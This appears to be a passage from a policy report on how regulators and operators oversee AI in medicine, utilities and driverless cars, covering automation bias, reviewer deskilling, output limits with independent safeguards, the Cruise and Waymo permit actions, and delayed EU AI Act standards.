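Most of these experiments tested clinicians on a few cases, while a hospital may use a tool for years. The MHRA's AI Airlock found that users may check outputs less closely as a system proves reliable, though this finding rests on the judgement of workshop participants, and the programme did not measure a decline. TORTUS, the note-taking tool, had a precision of 0.989 in realistic tests, so about one in 90 of the items it produced was wrong. At that rate, a doctor who has just approved 80 good items has little reason to expect the next one to be bad.

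MHRA therefore advises developers to monitor human oversight like any other safeguard, because it can change over a product's life. One suggestion from the workshops was to track how long reviewers spend on each output and how much they edit. Both measures are ambiguous, since a doctor may edit less because the drafts have improved. Clinicians also pointed out that they could not guarantee more than 99% accuracy in their own transcription, so a tool with some uncaught errors may be no worse than current practice.

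### Whether doctors lose the skill to check

A reviewer who relies on AI for long enough may lose the ability to judge without it. Reviewers would then catch fewer of the AI's errors, and the tool would be harder to withdraw, because doctors would do worse without it than they did before they started using it.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to spot growths in the bowel. The centres switched the AI on or off according to the date. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones (95% confidence interval for the drop, 1.6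 to 10.5 percentage points). With the AI switched on, the rate was 25.3%. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, said the heavier workload could explain the fall. He also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the large drops at the two best-performing centres may partly reflect a return to normal after an unusually good period.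 The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, but once they stopped using it, they were no better than at the start, adjusting for differences between patients.

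The Norwegian result does not rule out a loss, because the confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%. The two studies also measured different things, since the Norwegian doctors gave up AI entirely while the Polish doctors alternated between days with and without it. If the Polish doctors had grown used to the AI's prompts and searched less actively on days without it, their results would have fallen even with their skills intact. Inattentive and unskilled reviewers both miss errors, so this distinction matters less to a regulator than it may seem.

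Newcomers may instead fail to acquire the skill at all. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a coding task. In a quiz afterwards, those prompted to use an AI assistant scored 50% on average, and the others scored 67%. These studies give no comparable figure for junior doctors, but hospitals will depend on them as reviewers in 20 years.

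### Keeping reviewers alert

A hospital can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting known errors among the AI's outputs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls these "canaries" and treats missed ones as direct evidence of degraded judgement. If doctors catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between about 66% and 90%. To collect 50 real errors instead, the hospital would need about 2,500 outputs at an error rate of 2%, and someone would have to find the errors the reviewers missed. The software must reveal each planted error before it can reach a patient.

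*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that testing reviewers with planted errors measures only how well they detect the kinds of mistake testers thought to plant. If the planted errors are obvious, reviewers may catch 80% of them and still miss most subtle ones. Real errors from past incidents make better test cases than invented ones.

Another approach is to have doctors record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Researchers quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first. But answering unaided first can also lead to worse decisions. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Deference helps when the AI is usually right, as it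 was in that trial, and harms when it is wrong, so doctors have the most reason to answer first when nobody has verified the system.

The clinician's answer can influence the AI too. In a sample of cases from the same trial, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician answered first, but 3% of the time when the AI went first. A hospital that wants two separate opinions should therefore hide the clinician's answer from the AI as well.

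Warnings can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians in which three of the six AI recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the AI's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The signal would be least useful where all the models make the same mistake.

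Redesigning the screen may help human supervisors less than it appears to. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display for people checking the work of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. Users found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

### Who takes the blame

Suppose a hospital's AI drafts 300 discharge summaries a day, and a proper check takes three minutes. Checking them all would take 15 hours, but the hospital gives one doctor five hours. If 2% of the drafts contain a serious error and the doctor catches 30% of those, about four bad summaries go out every day with the doctor's approval on record. The hospital decided how much time the doctor had and the developer decided what the screen showed, but when a patient is harmed, that approval makes the doctor the easiest person to blame. The researcher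 Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

The law can add to the pressure. Browne Jacobson notes that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales, so an injured patient has to bring a claim against a person or an organisation. A doctor may also find it safer to agree with the system. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI quoted by the Science Media Centre, described an expert who overrules the AI, turns out to be wrong and then has to defend that decision. If doctors expect to be punished for overruling a system, the formal authority to do so is of little use.

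A regulator that relies on human review could ask for evidence about that review. The developer would report how many errors reviewers caught in tests, how many correct outputs they wrongly changed and how long they spent on each case. Hospitals would have to give their staff at least that much time, even if that meant putting fewer cases through the system. If a hospital allowed one minute for a check that took three in the developer's tests, it would breach the conditions of use and be primarily responsible for the missed errors.

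## How do regulators of power grids, water and nuclear plants handle AI?

A power or water company can usually install AI software without getting the product approved. Its regulator holds the company responsible for safe and reliable service, whatever software it uses. Medical regulators, by contrast, examine the product and leave much of the responsibility for its use to hospitals and doctors.

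Ofgem, which regulates gas and electricity in Great Britain, writes in *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026) that AI systems "cannot be fully tested, nor completely explained", but it considers its existing rules appropriate for them. An energy company that breaches its licence because of an AI system is still responsible for the breach and cannot pass that responsibility to its supplier. Ofgem can fine the company up to 10% of its turnover.

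A blackout on 9 August 2019 shows how Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, handles ordinary software, which it does not certify. After a lightning strike, the control system of the Hornsea One offshore wind farm reacted badly and the farm's output fell by 737 megawatts (MW). A gas power station also failed, and more than a million customers lost power. After Ofgem investigated, the owners of the two plants each agreed to pay £4.5 million.

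In the US, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the grid, which become binding once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. One requires transmission operators to assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes but lets them choose the software. In England and Wales, a water company commits an offence if it supplies water unfit to drink, unless it took all reasonable steps to prevent this. A court might one day have to decide whether those steps can include relying on an AI system that nobody could verify.

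Nuclear regulation is closer to product approval. An American nuclear plant can make many changes on its own, but it needs approval from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before making a change that would raise the likelihood of an accident more than minimally or make a new type of accident possible. An AI tool that searches manuals would normally need no approval, while AI in a reactor's shutdown system almost certainly would.

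### Binding rules and advice

Most of what these regulators have written specifically about AI is advice. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. The agencies, from seven countries, state that following the principles is voluntary. The nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the United States describe their joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), as neither a requirement nor guidance. NERC has released a white paper on AI in real-time grid operations, according to the American Public Power Association, but white papers are not binding.

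| Rule or document | Legal force | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ofgem's licence conditions | Binding | Fair treatment of customers and the ability to run the service, with or without AI |
| Ofgem's AI guidance | Good practice | Risk assessment, plans for failure, monitoring, staff skills |
| NERC standards that FERC has approved | Binding | Reliable operation of the main US grid, with or without AI |
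| NERC's white paper | Advice | AI in real-time grid operations |
| NRC regulations and plant licences | Binding | Nuclear safety, including approval of significant changes |
| Joint paper by three nuclear regulators | Neither requirement nor guidance | Principles for using AI at nuclear sites |
| CISA and partners' principles | Voluntary | AI in operational technology |

Ofgem published the second edition of its AI guidance in May 2026, with more on explaining AI decisions to the people they affect. It also runs a regular exercise in which companies test real or hypothetical uses of AI against its rules, as Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026) describes. In June 2026 it asked companies how they make sure their AI is safe and effective, to help it decide whether more guidance is needed, according to SmartestEnergy's *Ofgem issues call for input on AI* (2026).

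In 2024, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides and found them "generally sufficient" for AI, though some areas may need clarification. The NRC now calls AI "super intelligence" on its web pages. According to the NRC's *Super Intelligence*, an executive order of 29 September 2026 changed the name, and the new term refers to the same systems as before.

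### From forecasts to safety functions

The risk from an AI system in a power station or waterworks depends on what the system is used for. The three nuclear regulators sort uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much the system does by itself.

People have the most time to catch AI mistakes in forecasting and maintenance. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, describes the use of machine learning for forecasts in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). Operators can compare each hourly forecast with actual demand the same day, which gives them 8,760 comparisons a year. Operators also keep reserve power to cover errors. Forecasting is weakest in extreme weather, when accuracy matters most and past data are scarcest.

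AI can also advise staff. In November 2024 the company Atomic Canyon announced a document tool at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, reportedly the first generative AI installed on site at a US nuclear plant. In August 2026 it launched the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), which answers questions about regulations, technical reports and past events at other plants, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026). Staff, including some at Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors, had tried it for six months. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) cites IEEE Spectrum for the claim that nearly all 94 US reactors had been offered AI that year and most had accepted.

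There is little public evidence of how well NIVA works. World Nuclear News relies on statements from the company and a customer, and gives no error rate. The Electric Power Research Institute, which helped develop the tool, showed it to the NRC in March 2026. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026) includes a warning that all the screenshots showed "UNVERIFIED OUTPUT". An answer about a regulation is usually easy to check against the original, but Atomic Canyon is also developing a troubleshooting assistant, whose advice would bear more directly on decisions about equipment.

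Advice in a grid control room is riskier, because operators may have only minutes to act. ERCOT describes machine learning that gives operators recommendations in real time. Alarm software only informs operators, but its failure contributed to the North American blackout of August 2003, in which about 50 million people lost power. The software had stopped working at an Ohio utility, and operators there did not realise for over an hour. NERC standards now require control rooms to have a system that warns staff when the alarm software fails.

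With direct control, the AI changes the equipment's settings itself. CISA reports that some modern industrial controllers run small, pre-trained models for tasks such as balancing loads, and Ofgem gives battery storage as another example. Microsoft and the Department of Energy are working at US national laboratories on AI to automate the control of nuclear reactors, according to *Microsoft's $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center* (Larson, 2026). CISA advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and warns that problems can escalate before staff notice them. But a battery that steadies the grid's frequency may have to respond within about a second, which is too fast for a person to approve each action.

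Safety functions, such as shutting down a reactor or cutting power to a damaged line, allow the least error. CISA and its partners write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Smaller models may have a role, for example in detecting fallen live wires. A wire that falls on dry ground can draw too little current to trigger ordinary protection, and IEEE PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System Protection* lists neural networks that detect such faults among emerging applications. If a utility adds such a detector and keeps its existing protection, people are no less protected when the detector misses a fault, but a false alarm could still cut off a street's power for no reason.

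### Confining the AI

Engineers can use software they cannot verify if they surround it with simpler systems that they can verify. Suppose a waterworks adds chlorine to kill microbes, and every hour an AI proposes a target for the concentration at the outlet of the treatment tank. A conventional controller accepts only targets between 0.7 and 2 milligrams per litre. If the AI proposes 20, the controller rejects it, uses a preset target instead and alerts the staff. A separate shutdown system, with its own sensor and valve, stops the chlorine if the measured concentration exceeds 4. It uses no AI and takes no instructions from the controller.

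The controller only has to compare one number with two others, so engineers can test it thoroughly. The AI's inner workings matter much less, because most of its possible mistakes cannot affect the water. The three nuclear regulators recommend this kind of limit on outputs, partly because no method exists to quantify how likely an AI component is to fail.

Let *a* be the number of dangerous out-of-range proposals a year, *q*₁ the chance that the controller fails to reject one, and *q*₂ the chance that the shutdown system then fails too. If the two fail independently, the expected number of overdoses a year is

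*a* × *q*₁ × *q*₂

Each safeguard in the table is assumed to fail once in 1,000 times. In the last row, both are instead assumed to run on one computer, and a fault in it to disable both once in 1,000 times.

| Dangerous proposals | Safeguards | Average time between overdoses |
|---|---|---|
| One a week | Independent | About 19,000 years |
| Every hour | Independent | About 114 years |
| One a week | On the same computer | About 19 years |

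Even an AI that is always wrong would cause an overdose only about once a century, so the company does not need a precise error rate for it. The company needs to know that the safeguards are truly separate, because putting them on the same computer would raise the risk of an overdose more than making the AI wrong 100 times as often.

An AI that is always wrong would still be unacceptable, because the controller would let through about nine dangerous targets a year. Engineers usually design shutdown systems for rare use, and the nuclear regulators treat triggering these systems unnecessarily as a risk in itself. The company should therefore count the rejected proposals and switch the AI off if there are too many. CISA similarly advises operators to set thresholds for returning to conventional systems. For that to work, the company has to maintain the old system and keep staff who can run it.

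Google has used this design to cool its data centres. DeepMind, its AI laboratory, reported in 2018 that an AI chose the cooling settings every five minutes, a local control system checked each one against safety limits, and staff could return to ordinary automation at any time.

### Mistakes that limits do not catch

A proposal can be within the limits and still be dangerous. How well chlorine disinfects water depends on its concentration multiplied by the contact time, and this product must be higher in cold water. Suppose water spends 40 minutes in the tank and the product must reach 30 in summer and 60 in winter. The concentration must then be at least 0.75 in summer and 1.5 in winter. If an AI trained mostly on summer data proposes 0.8 in January, the controller accepts it, the shutdown system is not triggered, and the water leaves with just over half the disinfection it needs.

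Engineers who know the formula can have the controller calculate the lower limit from the temperature and the flow. In January the controller would then reject anything below 1.5. But the AI could choose only values from 1.5 to 2, so it would save less chemical. Tighter limits generally make a system safer and the AI less useful.

For some decisions, nobody has such a formula. The nuclear regulators describe an AI that analyses maintenance data from a plant's turbines and recommends which work to skip. Less maintenance could cause more unexpected turbine stops, which would shut down the reactor more often and strain its protection systems more. Each recommendation might look reasonable on its own, and the effect might take years to appear. A plant could limit how much maintenance the AI may remove in a year, or try the new schedule on one turbine first, but it would have to watch the results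 for a long time.

Limits at each site also don't prevent many sites from making the same mistake at once. Suppose one company's model controls 200 batteries of 10 MW each, and a faulty update switches them all from full discharge to full charge. Each battery stays within its own limits, but together they cause a 4,000 MW swing within seconds, more than twice the sudden loss of about 1,800 MW that the British grid operator prepares for. A similar failure occurred without AI in the 2019 blackout, when small generators with similar protection settings disconnected together and the grid lost about another 500 MW.

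One remedy is to cap how much capacity one model controls. In this example, 90 batteries would stay within the 1,800 MW. The company could also install updates at a few sites first, or limit how fast each battery changes its output. The nuclear regulators raise the same concern about AI at several reactors. NIVA only gives advice, but if its search missed an important safety report, staff at many plants could miss it too.

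Human review is a weak substitute for limits on AI in these settings because people tend to accept a machine's advice. The nuclear regulators point out that reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits of their present equipment and quickly recognise when one malfunctions, which they cannot do with a neural network.

### Are general duties enough?

Ofgem defends general duties by arguing that detailed rules would have to cover every eventuality, which is very difficult for a technology that changes so fast. A duty to maintain the electricity supply needs no amendment when an operator adopts a new AI model. Operators also know their equipment better than regulators or software companies do, and can fit the safeguards to it.

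The industry has resisted even detailed advice. Energy UK (2025), a trade association, objected that Ofgem's draft guidance was too prescriptive, for example in expecting every organisation to appoint an AI officer. It wanted softer wording, such as "could be" instead of "should be". Ofgem now asks companies only to consider the benefits of appointing one in its current guidance. A company whose model controls hundreds of batteries probably needs an AI officer, but a small supplier that uses AI to sort emails hardly does.

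One weakness of general duties is that fines come after the harm and may be much smaller than the losses. A 2013 study for Ofgem and the government valued electricity lost at peak times in winter at about £17,000 per megawatt-hour. At that rate, losing 1,000 MW for an hour would cost customers £17 million, but Ofgem could fine a company with a turnover of £50 million at most £5 million. The duties also do not apply to everyone. A 10 MW battery in Great Britain generally needs no generation licence, so the owners of the 200 batteries might not have to meet the licence conditions.

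Existing rules can also rest on assumptions that AI undermines. Nuclear Engineering International describes gaps in the NRC's guides, some of which imply that only certified professionals can carry out certain radiation safety tasks, although a language model could now track the rules and write the reports. The guides on safety-related software are adequate for AI, though they may need a supplement.

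### What suppliers disclose

Operators are responsible for AI that they may know little about. Ofgem accepts that operators may have limited influence on the AI's design and depend heavily on what the developer tells them. CISA wants operators' contracts to require suppliers to say which features use AI and where the models run, give notice if they discover that the AI can give improper advice, and let the operator turn it off. Neither Ofgem's guidance nor CISA's principles oblige suppliers to accept such terms.

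Some industrial equipment now comes with AI built in, and CISA notes that it may need an internet connection to work. A waterworks that replaces a worn-out pump controller may acquire AI without choosing to. Unless the supplier discloses the AI, the waterworks cannot assess its risk or set limits on it. A national grid company can insist on better terms, but a town that buys one controller every ten years has little bargaining power. Requiring suppliers to disclose AI in industrial equipment would help small buyers most. The EU has gone further by classifying AI used as a safety component in electricity, gas and water supply as high-risk.

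### What small utilities can manage

CISA advises operators to list every AI component, record its inputs and outputs, test it away from live equipment and plan for its failure. A large power company has engineers for this, but a small waterworks may have only a few staff, none with the time or training to apply CISA's 25 pages of advice. US law requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to their electronic systems, but most community water systems are smaller. WaterISAC, which shares security information among American water companies, publicised the CISA document the day after its release. Its notice, *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025), warned that attackers increasingly target industrial control systems.

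Small utilities could share the work. Three nuclear industry organisations helped to develop and validate NIVA, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026), so each plant did not have to start from nothing. Water companies could jointly pay for a laboratory that tests AI controllers and publishes suitable limits. But they would probably all buy the product that passed, and share its faults. A small utility can also decline to use AI. CISA tells operators to consider first whether an established technology would meet their needs, and a fixed dosing rule that the staff understand may be good enough.

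### Near misses

The three nuclear regulators wrote in 2024 that there was little experience with AI in nuclear safety and security. Duties that focus on results do not necessarily produce more evidence. If a controller at a water company rejects a dangerous proposal from an AI, the water stays safe and the company may have no duty to report what happened. CISA refers operators to a voluntary scheme for sharing information about cybersecurity incidents that involve AI. As with medical devices, a lack of reported accidents would not prove that the AI works well. Here, safeguards may also be preventing its mistakes from causing accidents.

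Regulators could ask companies to report how many of a model's proposals their controllers reject. The controllers can count rejections automatically, and the counts would show whether the model is getting worse before it causes an outage. They would miss bad proposals that fall within the controllers' limits, so companies would also have to check a sample of the accepted ones.

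## What does the step-by-step licensing of driverless cars show?

Driverless taxis have produced more public data than any other AI under staged approval. Companies must report their crashes to the federal government, and Alphabet's Waymo also publishes how far its cars drive. California has gradually opened more roads and areas to these cars. It has also withdrawn permission twice, from Cruise in 2023 and from Waymo, for freeways only, in November 2026.

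### California's permits

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues three kinds of permit. The first allows testing with a trained driver who can take over, the second allows testing with nobody at the wheel, and the third, for deployment, opens the cars to the public. Under rules adopted in April 2026, a company must complete 50,000 miles in each test phase, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It must also prepare a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

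The mileage alone is weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury crash show only that the rate is below 60 per million miles, while Waymo estimates the rate for human drivers in its cities at 3.77 per million. A car five times as dangerous as a human driver would still have about a 39% chance of driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash. The DMV therefore has to rely more on the safety case and on limits on where and when the cars may drive.

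Each permit limits the car to certain roads, speeds and weather, a set of conditions engineers call its operational design domain. Waymo's first permit for driverless testing, in 2018, covered parts of five towns in Northern California, according to Automotive Fleet. By late 2025 Waymo was serving the public on the San Francisco Peninsula, in San Jose and in much of Los Angeles, and on 21 November the DMV enlarged the permitted area again, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. The April 2026 rules also let the DMV restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather without suspending the whole permit. During an emergency, local officials can close an area to driverless cars, and companies must direct their fleets to leave within two minutes.

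To charge fares, a company needs separate permission from the California Public Utilities Commission. On 14 August 2026, the Commission approved Waymo's filing on its enlarged area (CPUC 2026), almost nine months after the DMV agreed to the expansion. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, 36 companies have permits to test with a driver, but only six have received one to test without a driver, and only three have received one to deploy driverless cars.

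### Federal crash reports and recalls

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated cars since 2021. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that the requirement at first covered any physical contact, but since June 2025 has set a minimum level of damage close to the one for police reports. Companies have five days to report the most serious crashes.

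The change removes many minor crashes from the data. Teoh and colleagues judged 78% of 736 earlier crashes too minor for a reasonable person to have reported to the police. But the federal order still does not require companies to report their mileage, so researchers cannot calculate a crash rate for a company that keeps its mileage private. California's new rules require mileage data.

A company that finds a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days and fix it free of charge. If the company disputes the defect, NHTSA can investigate and order a recall. For driverless cars, a recall usually means a software update. Waymo owns its whole fleet, so it can install an update in every car without waiting for owners to visit a garage.

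It is harder to find out whether the update works. In December 2025 Waymo recalled software that let cars stop for a school bus and then drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Every affected car already had the new version. Coglianese (2026) reported in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that NHTSA opened an inquiry into that fix in November 2026 because most of the known incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it.

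### Cruise loses its permits

In August 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, collided with a fire engine in San Francisco. The DMV then had the company halve its fleet. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of another Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

DMV officials met the company the next day. They later said Cruise had shown them video that ended when the car first stopped, and that they had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired concluded in January 2024 that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and that Cruise's staff had not pointed out the dragging.

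On 24 October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, mainly because it said the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise recalled 950 cars to update how their software behaved after a collision, but the update could not restore the DMV's trust in the company's reports, on which any staged approval depends. Cruise never got the permits back. In 2024 it agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA over incomplete crash reports and a $500,000 criminal fine over a false one. That December, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis.

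### California bars Waymo from freeways

Waymo began offering freeway rides to selected passengers in November 2025. In April and May 2026 its cars drove into freeway construction zones 13 times, according to The Washington Times (2026). Five of these incidents were in the Phoenix area on 19 April and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Such clusters are unsurprising because the cars all run the same software and will probably make the same mistake at the same closure. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the incidents to software that sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

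Waymo stopped freeway rides in May, updated its software in June and began carrying passengers on freeways again on 29 July, starting in Phoenix (Engadget, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, 2026). But its cars entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November and three times on 9 November (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). In one incident, three cars drove into a construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

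On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets. On 19 November it filed two recalls, each apparently covering its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One was for a failure to respond properly to police directing traffic by hand, which Waymo had fixed by 6 November. The other was for a fault involving closed freeway lanes. By 30 November Waymo had no software fix for that fault and was keeping the cars off freeways instead.

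| | Cruise, October 2023 | Waymo, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A crash that injured a pedestrian, and the company's account of it | Repeated entry into construction zones after an earlier fix, with no collisions or injuries |
| What the DMV stopped | All driverless operation in California | Driverless operation on California freeways |
| What could continue | Testing with a driver | Service on city streets, and freeway testing with a driver |
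| Condition for return | Complete the DMV's steps for reinstatement to its satisfaction | Show that the cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations |
| Outcome | Cruise never regained the permits | The bar was still in force at the end of November |

The DMV acted against Waymo before anyone was hurt, and it barred the company's cars only from the roads where the problem had occurred. But the reported condition for return sets no maximum failure rate. If Waymo's cars encountered 300 freeway closures without entering one, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a fleet that encountered 500 closures a week would enter about five of them.

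### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Waymo reports that its driverless cars had 82% fewer injury crashes over 271.3 million miles through June 2026 than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its cars were in about 180 of these crashes, while the expected number for human drivers was about 1,020. The comparison covers everyone driving passenger vehicles on ordinary streets in the same areas, with more weight on the places where Waymo drives most. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and takes them from its federal reports, so outsiders can check them.

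The comparison excludes freeways, so it doesn't cover the roads that California has closed to Waymo. It also depends on an estimate that 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. The true share of unreported crashes may differ between cities.

Waymo's cars often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues considered serious enough to report to the police, 31 involved an empty Waymo. Empty cars can explain only part of the gap, because crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also 82% less frequent, and a Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

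The human drivers include people who are drunk or distracted, and many drive older cars. To account for the age of the cars, the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, also compared Waymo with newer human-driven vehicles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90% fewer than the newer ones, so the age of the cars seems to explain little of the difference.

Teoh and colleagues provide the best outside check, although they too relied on Waymo's mileage figures. They read descriptions of Waymo's crashes over about 50 million driverless miles through 2024, picked out the crashes a reasonable person would have reported, and compared them with police records for human drivers. Waymo had 68% fewer crashes overall and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in all crashes was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher, but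 that figure is based on two crashes.

The two analyses reach very similar results on injuries overall but use very different human baselines. For San Francisco, Waymo expects 6.71 injury crashes per million miles from human drivers, while Teoh and colleagues count 1.27. Much of the difference is probably because Waymo adds unreported crashes and gives more weight to busy streets, whereas Teoh and colleagues use police reports from the whole urban area. Both choices are defensible, but a regulator setting a pass mark would have to choose one.

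Even a large reduction in crashes does not show that the cars are safe enough. Teoh and colleagues point out that average human driving is a lower standard than the driving people are capable of. Waymo says it uses its safety case to decide whether each software release is safe enough, and later checks that process against the crash data.

### Why deaths take longer to judge

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, estimated that driverless cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that their fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. The figure comes from the rule of three, which here means dividing three by the US rate at the time, about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

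Waymo had almost reached that distance by June 2026, but one of its cars had been involved in a fatal crash. In January 2025 a speeding car hit stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but the death counts in the comparison because the national death rate includes deaths regardless of fault. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

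The table shows why comparing injuries gives an answer sooner than comparing deaths. The first two rows use Waymo's human baselines. The last uses the rate from the study by Teoh and colleagues at which drivers are involved in fatal crashes on ordinary streets. That rate counts every driver in a crash, so it is higher than RAND's and the required distance is shorter.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers in 271 million miles | Waymo's crashes | Miles without such a crash needed to show a rate below the human one |
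|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,020 | 180 | 0.8 million |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 14 million |
| Death | 6 | Not published separately | 136 million |

If Waymo's cars had fatal crashes at one-fifth the human rate, they would have been in about one fatal crash by now, but the number could easily have been zero or three by chance. So Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to compare deaths in a statistically meaningful way.

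Fewer injuries usually mean fewer deaths, but some rare failures could kill people without first causing many minor injuries. A car that drives at speed into a closed lane may do so ten times without touching anyone and then hit a road crew. The DMV therefore has good reason to treat these incidents as a danger, even though Waymo's overall injury record is good. That record also combines many versions of the software, so it is weaker evidence about the latest one.

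### What hospitals and utilities lack

Regulators can measure how much driverless cars are used simply by counting miles, and they can use police records as a baseline for human drivers. Hospitals usually lack both kinds of data for AI, since the FDA's incident database doesn't record usage and few hospitals know how often their doctors make the same mistakes without AI. Failures on the road are also easier to see than missed diagnoses. For example, a construction crew notices when a taxi drives through its cones.

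Hospitals can confine an AI tool to one ward or one type of patient, much as California confined Waymo to a few towns. Switching a tool off can be harder. When Waymo stopped driving on freeways, passengers could take a slower route or another taxi, but a hospital needs staff who can still do the work without the tool.

Power companies already measure output and outages, so they have better counts than hospitals. But major blackouts are rare, so their baseline rate is as hard to use as the one for road deaths. Ofgem does not approve software, so it has no AI permit to narrow as the DMV narrowed Waymo's. It could instead require companies to hold regular drills in which they switch a particular task, such as controlling batteries, back to conventional software.

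## What happens when a law requires proof before the standards for it exist?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of high-risk AI to show, before sale, that their systems meet a list of safety requirements. The technical standards meant to explain how to do this were late. On 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties were due to begin, an amending regulation postponed them by 12 to 16 months.

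### Which systems count as high-risk

One route to high-risk status covers AI that is a product under certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, if the product needs assessment by an outside body. Medical software needs this assessment if it is class IIa or above, which includes Prof. Valmed, the German tool that answers doctors' questions. Cars, aircraft and, since the 2026 amendment, machinery fall under their own laws, which are to incorporate similar requirements later.

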